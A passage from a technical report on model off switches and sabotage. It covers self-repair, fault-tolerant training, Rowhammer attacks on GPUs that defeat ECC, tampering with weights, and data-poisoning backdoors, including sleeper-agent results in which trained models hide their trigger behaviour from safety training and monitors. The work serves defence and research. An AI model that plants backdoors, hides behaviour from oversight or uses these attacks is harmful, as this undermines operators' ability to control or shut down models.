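Wang and Bagci found this order only for short answers. It did not hold reliably for code, multi-step reasoning and other long tasks. They also spread the damage widely, so their results may not apply to a model that loses a few critical neurons and collapses all at once.

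### When later layers compensate

When researchers remove one part of a network, later layers sometimes change their output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, although the weights don't change.

To measure it, they look at the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

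self-repair = change in the final score − change in the removed part's own contribution

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network made up for 60 percent of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score, partly because a later attention layer increased its contribution.

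The other reason was that some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading token. Suppose a head adds 1 to that score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the MLP doesn't subtract the 0.7, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. This counts as self-repair even though no other component replaces the head.

Training with random faults could in theory teach a model to compensate for them, but this model was not trained this way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident and so reward the ability to cope.

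#### Why self-repair is unreliable

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text instead of factual statements. They found self-repair in many later layers of every family, but it rarely made up for the whole loss. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes later parts of the model overcorrected, giving the correct token a higher score than before the removal.

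Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the numbers in a token's list smaller overall, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. If the score was 10 and the head contributed 0.5, removing the head leaves 9.5, and scaling that up by 2 percent gives 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has taken over the head's job.

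Part of the rest came from small groups of neurons, which differed from text to text. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. An operator could not simply find one backup neuron and disable it along with the head.

Rushing and Nanda also consider whether each layer refines a running guess at the next token. If so, when a head is missing, a later head that can do the same job would do it because it has not yet been done. Consistent with this idea, some heads that act as backups on one kind of text perform the main job on others. But certain heads with basic functions seem to have no replacement.

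Self-repair makes ablation harder to interpret, because a part may appear unimportant when other parts compensate for its removal. A possible off switch might also work on the few prompts used to test it but fail on others. Self-repair has limits, however, and did not make up for the loss of Llama-7B's super weight.

### Training models with faults present

Developers can also train a network to tolerate faults. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of language models with about 8 million to 930 million weights on simulated faulty hardware. They set random groups of four numbers to zero in the main calculations of attention and the MLPs. Each group had a fixed chance of being zeroed, up to 20 percent depending on the model, and the zeroed groups changed with every piece of text.

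Like dropout, this penalizes reliance on any single weight. A model that depends on one weight with a 10 percent failure rate goes wrong on a tenth of its training text. If any one of four such weights is enough and they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times.

Keeping four copies of everything would take four times the storage, but other kinds of redundancy need less. To protect the numbers 2, 5 and 4, one could store a second copy of each, or just their sum, 11. If the 5 is lost, 11 − 2 − 4 recovers it. Error-correcting codes work on this principle, and the best ones need only a fixed proportion of extra storage, however much data they protect.

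#### How the cost of protection changes with size

McCourt and colleagues measured how much of each model was still doing useful work. If a model with 100 million weights performs as well under faults as an ordinary model with 60 million weights does on perfect hardware, its useful share is 60 percent. They fitted this curve for a model with N weights and unlimited training data:

ln(useful share) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

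Here n is the logarithm of N divided by a reference size, and the three constants depend on the fault rate. The useful share falls as models grow, but beyond a certain size the squared term dominates and the share rises again.

If the models' protection came from copies, the share should keep falling. McCourt and colleagues therefore think large models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code. They have not yet found such a code inside the models, so the evidence is indirect.

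The curve cannot rise forever, because a faulty model should not outperform a perfect one of the same size. McCourt and colleagues expect the useful share either to level off or to collapse at larger sizes, depending on the fault rate. Testing this would take models with around 100 billion weights and roughly 100 million hours of processor time. At the sizes they tested, the protection also required more training text to reach the same performance, especially at high fault rates.

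#### Comparison with ordinary models

Models trained without faults began to deteriorate as soon as faults appeared. At high enough fault rates, training them on more text made them worse. McCourt and colleagues suspect that super weights are the cause, because earlier research found that the number of unusually large features grows as training continues. Models trained with faults barely deteriorated until the fault rate exceeded the one used in their training.

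These results are encouraging for anyone running models on unreliable hardware, but they do not show that the models would resist sabotage, because the faults were random and nobody searched the finished models for critical weights or neurons. Xie and colleagues' work on refusal suggests that training with parts switched off can also protect against deliberate removal, although they switched off chosen neurons as well as random ones.

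The faults were also fairly mild, because McCourt and colleagues assume hardware that detects every wrong result and replaces it with a zero. A flipped exponent bit in ordinary memory can do far more harm than a zero. They also introduced no faults into normalisation, the table that converts tokens into numbers or the final step that scores the next token, so any of these could still contain a single point of failure.

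### The cost to an off switch

Redundancy that protects a model from sabotage also makes it harder to shut down by changing a few weights. In the network of 1,000 equal neurons, silencing 200 of them does no serious damage, whether it is done by a saboteur or by an operator trying to shut the network down.

An operator with full access to the weights can erase all 1,000 neurons almost as easily as one, but an attacker who depends on a few bit flips cannot. When the goal is complete shutdown, redundancy therefore hinders the attacker much more than the operator.

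Redundancy is a bigger problem when the operator wants to turn off one behaviour and keep the rest. Erasing everything would defeat the purpose, and switching off a few neurons may fail because others take over. Switching off more might work, but it would also put more of the model's ordinary abilities at risk.

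## Whether an attacker can flip bits in GPU memory

Researchers who study bit flips usually control the model, so they change its weights with ordinary software. An outsider needs another way to reach the memory. On some graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, an outsider can use Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. Researchers first showed in 2025 that Rowhammer works on an Nvidia GPU, and in August 2026 they got past the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as a defence.

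### How Rowhammer disturbs memory

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell regularly. GDDR6, a type of memory used in many graphics cards, does this every 32 milliseconds. Each access to a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little faster. After enough accesses, a weak cell can lose so much charge before its next refresh that its bit flips.

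The attacker never accesses the victim's data directly, so ordinary permissions do not prevent the attack. Many memory chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

An attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, but does not need administrator rights. The attacker could be another customer of a cloud service that shares one GPU among several users, or could hide the program in software that the victim downloads. Typing prompts into a chatbot is not enough unless the chatbot can run code on the GPU.

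Attackers also cannot flip whichever bit they like, because only some cells are weak enough. To damage a model, they need one of its important bits to sit in a weak cell.

### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto carried out GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on GPU memory. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, they reduced a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit. The flip changed the exponent of one weight, which can make the weight enormous (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). They attacked image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories, so 0.1 percent is what guessing would give. They did not test a large language model.

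Nvidia responded in July 2025 by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can detect and repair some bit flips. The Toronto researchers had found that ECC stopped GPUHammer but could slow AI models on the A6000 by up to 10 percent.

GPUBreach, also from Toronto, and two independent attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in April 2026. All three used bit flips to corrupt the records that determine which memory a program may use. This let them take control of the whole computer, not just damage data on the card. The computer's IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the main memory a graphics card can reach. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off, as it is by default on many machines. GPUBreach worked even with it on. ECC still stopped all three attacks.

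*GPUThor*, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, produced far more flips than the earlier attacks, all with ECC off (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
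| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

Even 16 flips per gigabyte can be enough to wreck a model. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so GPUHammer would hit about one of these per gigabyte and GPUThor about 7,000 on the same card. Some of these hits would do no harm, because some weak cells can only change from 1 to 0, and the top exponent bit of a small weight is already 0.

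Damage that leaves every weight looking normal is harder to cause. Guo and colleagues found at most 62 critical bits of this kind in any language model they tested. If weak cells are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the 62 sits in a weak cell is less than one in eight million at GPUHammer's rate, and roughly one in a thousand at GPUThor's rate on the A6000. These odds assume that the model stays in one place in memory, and an attacker who can influence where the weights sit would have a better chance.

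### Why error correction stopped being enough

The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two. A simple code with the same abilities stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

| Flips in 0000 | Stored bits | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closer of the two valid patterns |
| 2 | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot repair it, because both patterns are equally close |
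| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" it to 1111, which is wrong |

Real ECC needs much less storage, about 6 percent of the memory on these cards. It divides the data into overlapping groups of bits and records whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the groups containing it no longer match their records, and that combination of groups identifies the bit. As with the four copies, three flips in one block can produce a wrong value without any warning.

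GPUHammer caused so few flips that two almost never landed in the same block. Each block probably holds 128 bits, which form 8,128 possible pairs. If each bit flips independently with a small probability p, then:

chance of two flips in a block ≈ 8,128 × p²

Because the formula squares p, a hundred times as many flips produce about ten thousand times as many double flips. At GPUHammer's rate, the formula predicts about two double flips in a million gigabytes. At GPUThor's rate, it predicts about 260 in the quarter of a gigabyte that the researchers tested on the A5000, and they found 306. The close match suggests that GPUThor overcame ECC mainly by causing so many flips.

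With ECC off, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips across all four cards. The A6000, which they owned, was the only card on which they could test the attack with ECC on. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on, so those customers lacked even this protection.

#### Crashes

On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of 11 in a day, or about one every two hours. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. At one error an hour, the card would be out of service up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues estimate that the A5000 would fail every 20 minutes, which would put it out of service up to half the time. After enough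 errors, a card also reports itself as defective.

A saboteur who only wants to stop a model can do so without damaging any weights. ECC turns some otherwise undetected damage into a crash, which helps prevent wrong answers but still stops the model.

#### Taking over the computer

The researchers also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on. They needed about four days to find suitable errors and less than two minutes to use them. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors they found on the A6000, 26 could be used for the takeover, but only with the IOMMU off. They also found one silent error, which worked even with the IOMMU on.

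Taking full control of the computer matters more than the bit flips themselves, because an attacker who has it can change any weight directly and doesn't need a single point of failure. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000.

### Which cards are affected

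The researchers also tried GPUThor on several other Nvidia cards.

| Cards | Memory type | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes |
| A10, RTX 3080 Mobile | GDDR6 | None found |
| L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None found |
| A30 | HBM2 | None found |

Memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 uses GDDR6 and belongs to the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards, but it produced no flips. The earlier attacks affected a wider range of GDDR6 cards. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers tested 25 GDDR6 cards in the April work and found most vulnerable, including the consumer RTX 3060. They could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

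Many of the largest AI models run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor. Nvidia reported no bit flips on cards with HBM2e, and the Toronto team found none on the A30. These studies therefore do not show that Rowhammer can flip bits on the hardware that runs a leading commercial model.

HBM may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues think the unaffected cards may have different defences, which a more sophisticated attack could overcome. They also warn that the A100, an older data-centre card with HBM, uses ECC with the same limits, so triple flips there would still allow a takeover. But they have not produced any flips on an A100. The A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so crashing other users' programs would be harder.

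### Nvidia's advice after GPUThor

Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August 2026, about four months after the researchers privately reported the problem. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but no longer treats it as a complete defence. It also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. It recommends its data-centre products for systems that need more assurance.

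The IOMMU makes it harder to take over the computer, but does not prevent crashes or damage to weights on the card. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress, but ECC can "repair" a triple flip to the wrong value without triggering an alarm. The simplest protection is to give each customer a whole card, but this costs more, and an owner who runs untrusted code on an unshared card is still exposed.

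A driver update cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. The researchers suggest stronger ECC that can repair several flips at once, or memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both require new hardware, and stronger ECC would take up more storage and slow the card further.

### Changing weights without Rowhammer

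In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed another way to change a model while it is running. Its demonstration relied on software or firmware (the low-level code built into hardware) that already had permission to write to memory, not on electrically disturbing memory cells.

Many operators check a model's files before loading them. Eclypsium says this is not enough, because a component with enough privileges can still alter the weights once they are in memory (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

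This attacker needs much more initial access than a Rowhammer attacker, but can then write any value anywhere, which makes subtle changes possible. Eclypsium suggests that the attacker could make a coding model recommend an unsafe software package or weaken the checks that confirm a website's identity. ECC offers no protection, because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever value a program writes.

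Eclypsium sells products that protect hardware and firmware, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this risk. Nvidia, which had responded to the Rowhammer researchers with security notices, was a partner in this demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026).

### Checking weights while a model runs

An operator can catch both kinds of tampering by checking the weights after loading as well as before. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and almost certainly changes if even one bit does. The operator stores the correct hash for each part of the model and recalculates it from time to time to see whether it still matches.

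A standard language model reads nearly all its weights whenever it generates a token, so checking the hashes of all the weights once every 1,000 tokens would add only about 0.1 percent to the amount of data it reads, plus the work of calculating the hashes. Anything the model writes between the damage and the next check could still be wrong.

A hash reveals damage to the weights but can't repair it, so the operator also needs a clean copy. An attacker who controls the whole computer could alter the checking program or the stored hashes, so the check is safest when run on separate hardware.

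These checks could also interfere with an off switch. If an operator disables a model by deleting a super weight, a system that automatically repairs damaged weights would restore that weight. The operator would have to turn off the repair system first, or give it a new hash that matches the disabled model.

### Demonstrations, simulations and real attacks

GPUHammer damaged image classifiers on a real card, and GPUThor also caused its crashes and takeovers on real hardware. But the GPUThor experiments corrupted memory records, not the weights of a language model. It is reasonable to infer from these results that an attacker could use silent errors to corrupt a model's weights.

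The strongest evidence about language models comes from simulations. Liu and Chen, Guo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues changed bits in software, where they could reliably flip any bit they chose. Their results show what a successful flip would do, while the Rowhammer studies show how often an attacker could cause one on certain cards. Multiplying the two, as in the estimates above, gives only a rough idea of the risk, because weak cells differ from card to card and attackers may have some control over where a model is stored in memory.

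No one is publicly known to have sabotaged a deployed AI model by flipping bits. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, and the accounts of GPUThor and Eclypsium's work describe only demonstrations. But some attacks could have gone unrecorded, because a crash caused by Rowhammer could easily be mistaken for faulty hardware and a silent error might never be noticed.

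## Backdoors as hidden switches

An attacker who cannot reach a model's memory may still be able to supply some of the text it learns from, and so plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a conditional rule stored in the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes it with a function V, which equals 1 for any input x that contains the trigger and 0 for every other input:

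if V(x) = 1, the model does what the attacker chose

if V(x) = 0, the model answers normally

The attacker might make the trigger produce something narrow, such as insecure code, or make it produce gibberish, in which case the trigger is an off switch for that one response.

Someone plants a backdoor deliberately, whereas a super weight emerges in ordinary training. Anyone with a copy of the model can look for a super weight, and removing it ruins every answer. A model with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, and standard tests are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model's owner may not know the backdoor exists. The person who planted it knows the trigger and can use it even if they can only type prompts, because using it changes no weights. Owners can also plant triggers to protect their own models, but most research concerns triggers that the owner does not want.

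### How a trigger passes through a model

Researchers at the French institute Inria traced this process in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted backdoors in them. One fixed phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. These backdoors suit research because they are harmless and software can easily check which language the model wrote in.

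Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the French trigger in the version with 8 billion weights. They ran the model with the trigger and with a corrupted copy of it, then moved activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time. They scored how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones and calculated:

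share of effect restored = (score after the move − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

Suppose the triggered score is 5 and the corrupted score is −1. If moving one component's output raises the corrupted score to 2.7, that component restores 3.7 of the 6 points between the two scores, or about 62 percent of the effect.

The MLP in the last layer, which turns the signal into French words, restored about that much. Trigger recognition was spread more widely across attention heads in the early layers, which gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last one. No head restored more than about 3 percent. The residual stream then carries the signal through the middle layers in a form that the researchers' language detectors mostly classified as English, so a monitor that looked for signs of French in those layers would miss it.

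The backdoor's whole signal passes through the trigger's last token, which makes that token a single point of failure. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations there in any one layer, about 95 percent or more of the backdoor's effect disappeared. But the same activations also help the model continue the text sensibly, and corrupting them sometimes produced nonsense. An operator also cannot simply delete the weak point, because it is a position in the text rather than a set of weights.

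The backdoor also shares parts with the model's ordinary language ability. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the two sets shared three to six heads, when chance would give almost none. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder to predict, with or without the trigger. It had little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had trained on so much French that it had become a default.

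### Features that recognise a trigger and features that control it

In September 2026 the same group looked for smaller parts that an operator could remove with less damage. In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), they trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and compared each feature's activity on prompts with a trigger, ordinary translation requests, and samples of the models' training text. The translation requests helped them rule out features that respond to French or German in general.

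They scored how well each feature recognised a trigger:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature, and precision is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A feature with 95 percent recall and 19 percent precision has an F1 score of 0.32 out of a possible 1.

In the 8-billion-weight model, the best features in attention, the MLPs and the residual stream all scored 1 or almost 1, but only those in the residual stream gave much control. In a middle layer, ablating selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent, and the share that continued in German from 92 percent to zero. Strengthening one residual-stream feature made 89 percent of ordinary English prompts continue in French, while strengthening attention or MLP features did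 so for at most 2 percent. The attention and MLP features apparently respond to the trigger without passing its signal on.

Ablating the selected features at the last layer was too late to reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71 percent before the ablation and 77 percent after.

Turning German on was much harder than turning it off. When Antoun and colleagues tested the layers one by one, strengthening a German trigger feature never switched more than 1 percent of ordinary prompts to German. They suggest this is because the model had seen too little German, which made up less than 1 percent of its training text. But a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggers switched 93 percent of ordinary prompts, so the trigger features may be the wrong ones to strengthen.

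The method failed in the largest model, which has 24 billion weights, because its autoencoders did not train reliably. The study therefore does not show whether anyone could find or remove that model's triggers this way. Size may still help in one respect, because a single feature in a larger model might reveal several backdoors. Some features in the 8-billion-weight model responded to both triggers, while none in the 1-billion-weight model did.

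These figures are also the best from many training runs, and the autoencoders were trained on extra examples of the triggers. Without the extra examples, ablation in the same layer lowered the French rate by at most 38 percentage points, instead of 79. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot supply such examples. When the autoencoders were trained without any triggers, the model still continued 39 percent of triggered prompts in French or German after the best valid ablations in a later layer.

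### Removing a backdoor at one point

The Gaperon results suggest that an operator who knows the trigger can sometimes suppress a backdoor in a single layer. They also show that the feature that best reveals a backdoor may be useless for removing it, and that a part the backdoor needs may also serve other functions.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that a single direction in a model's activations captured most of a backdoor's behaviour. This direction overlapped with others that support refusal, so removing it on its own made the model less safe. Their method therefore removes the backdoor while holding refusal fixed.

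Suppose a model has two channels, refusal depends only on the first, and the backdoor's direction is (0.6, 0.8). With activations of 5 and 10, the backdoor's strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Changing the second activation from 10 to −3.75 reduces that strength to zero and leaves refusal at 5.

Kim and colleagues edit more than 20 layers of a real model in turn, correcting for the side effects of earlier edits, but the operator has to know the trigger first. Their method had the lowest average rate of backdoor activation among the defences they compared, and reduced that rate to zero for backdoors that insert malicious code.

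Researchers disagree about how compact backdoors are. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes suppressing a minimal set of neurons whose activations change when the trigger is present. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether removing parts of a model would destroy a backdoor before it destroyed general ability. One backdoor, which affected the sentiment of the model's answers, persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. Removing parts at random may therefore wreck the model before it disables such a backdoor.

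### How many documents it takes

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, even though larger models usually learn from more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

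The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the training text shrank as the models grew.

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
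| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

At every model size, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater dilution.

In fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate also depended on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean examples in the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

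A defender who filters training data therefore has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because removing a fixed percentage may leave enough behind. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

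### Whether backdoors survive later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the bad behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Souly and colleagues add that backdoors were more likely to persist in the larger models.

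Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. An outsider is more likely to be able to influence pretraining than later stages, because much of the pretraining text comes from the public web.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text of three models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a malicious command.

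The more effective of two kinds of trigger worked on 13 percent of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion. In the largest model, the rate was 92 percent after the first stage of clean training and 93 percent after the last. The backdoored agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

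These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance, the total would be:

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93 percent

A high score therefore does not mean the trigger usually works the first time, but an attacker may need it to work only once.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, since their 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective kind of trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts in the largest model. The two studies measured different behaviours, but together they suggest that planting a backdoor takes much less poison than making it survive reliably. Hu and colleagues also trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their results do not show how persistence changes when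 larger models train on more text.

Defences have improved since *Sleeper Agents*. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) reproduced the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in a model with 7 billion weights and cut its success rate from 47 percent to zero without knowing the trigger. They had noticed that different triggers shift a model's activations in fairly similar ways, so they repeatedly searched for a shift that caused unwanted behaviour and trained the model to behave safely despite it.

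In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. The model proposes a possible trigger, software tests whether it causes the bad behaviour, and training rewards proposals that do. The models became able to name the right trigger suddenly, within a few training steps. Fine-tuning against the recovered triggers reduced the success of five kinds of backdoor by an average of 73 percent, and a filter based on the recovered triggers detected triggers with 96 percent accuracy.

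Both methods need a description of the bad behaviour to look for. A defender who expects insecure code may therefore miss a backdoor that does something else.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors that no practical inspection can detect. They considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

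Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The theorem states that a dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to a model trained by any method, and that no efficient inspector who can only query the model can detect it. Without the key, the inspector could not find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing examples of altered inputs would not help anyone make new ones, because the trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce.

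That theorem does not promise to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The second theorem does, but only for certain simple networks. It assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve even with the best algorithms. For a training method called random Fourier features, no efficient inspector could then tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. The trigger can also be very small. For an input of d numbers and any ε above zero, it needs to change only about:

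d^ε numbers

With 10,000 numbers and an ε of 0.25, that is about 10.

In these networks, the first layer's weights stay random and training changes only the last layer, whereas training a language model changes all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden this well could survive such training. The theorem rules out any efficient inspection method that works on every kind of network, but it does not show that inspecting a language model's weights is useless.

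They also proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. Further training would then not remove the backdoor, although an owner might notice that the training had no effect.

A customer who cannot rely on inspection can try to control how the model is made. The customer would have to check the data and the training program, and also supply or verify the random numbers that training starts from, because the dishonest trainer in the second theorem tampers only with those numbers. Another option is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This can cancel a trigger, but only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

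#### When the attacker controls only the data

An attacker who can only poison data has less power to hide a trigger. Kaneko considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on training examples, which mark how the model should respond to each input. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. Its error rate is limited by:

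error of the copy ≤ the larger of (share of triggers missed, share of false alarms)

If the attacker trains a backdoor that misses 5 percent of triggers and reacts to 1 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The attacker could not plant a rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

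This result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls more than the labels. It is also of limited use to someone inspecting an unfamiliar model. The defender must already have many examples of triggered inputs, and the proof covers identifying the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Backdoors made by flipping bits

An attacker with access to the hardware could in principle add a backdoor after training, using Rowhammer to flip bits in the stored weights. Adding a backdoor this way is harder than breaking a model, because the flips have to create a new behaviour and leave the model's other behaviour intact.

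*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports a backdoor made by flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in ResNet-20, a small network that sorts low-resolution pictures into ten categories. The trigger worked on 95 percent of images, and accuracy on images without the trigger was 91 percent.

Real memory chips make this less predictable, because each has its own pattern of weak cells and extra bits may flip by accident. *ROBBIN* (Roy and Wang, 2026) accounted for those patterns on three ordinary computer memory chips. In the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the trigger worked nearly 90 percent of the time, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83 percent.

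A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has almost 60,000 times as many bits as that ResNet-20, and it has to produce long texts instead of choosing among ten categories. Neither result shows that a few flips could give such a model a working backdoor. An operator who regularly checks the stored weights against a hash would also detect the flips, but would miss a backdoor planted in training, because it is already in the weights when the operator calculates the first hash.

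## Off switches built into the weights on purpose

A model's owner can use some of the same methods as an attacker. A hidden trigger can make a model either misbehave or stop, and an owner can remove important weights from a model and keep them as a key.

A dependable off switch must be available to the people responsible for the model whenever they need it, and to nobody else. It must stop everything they want to stop, be hard to reverse, and reach every copy of the model.

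Deleting a super weight meets this standard poorly, because anyone who can edit a copy of the model can do it, it affects only that copy, and restoring one number reverses it.

### Locking a model with a key

Model locking makes "off" the normal state, so the model is useless until someone supplies a key. The key lists positions in the network and the value that belongs in each one:

key = {(position 1, value 1), (position 2, value 2), …}

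The owner saves these values in the key and sets them to zero in the model. Writing them back restores the model exactly.

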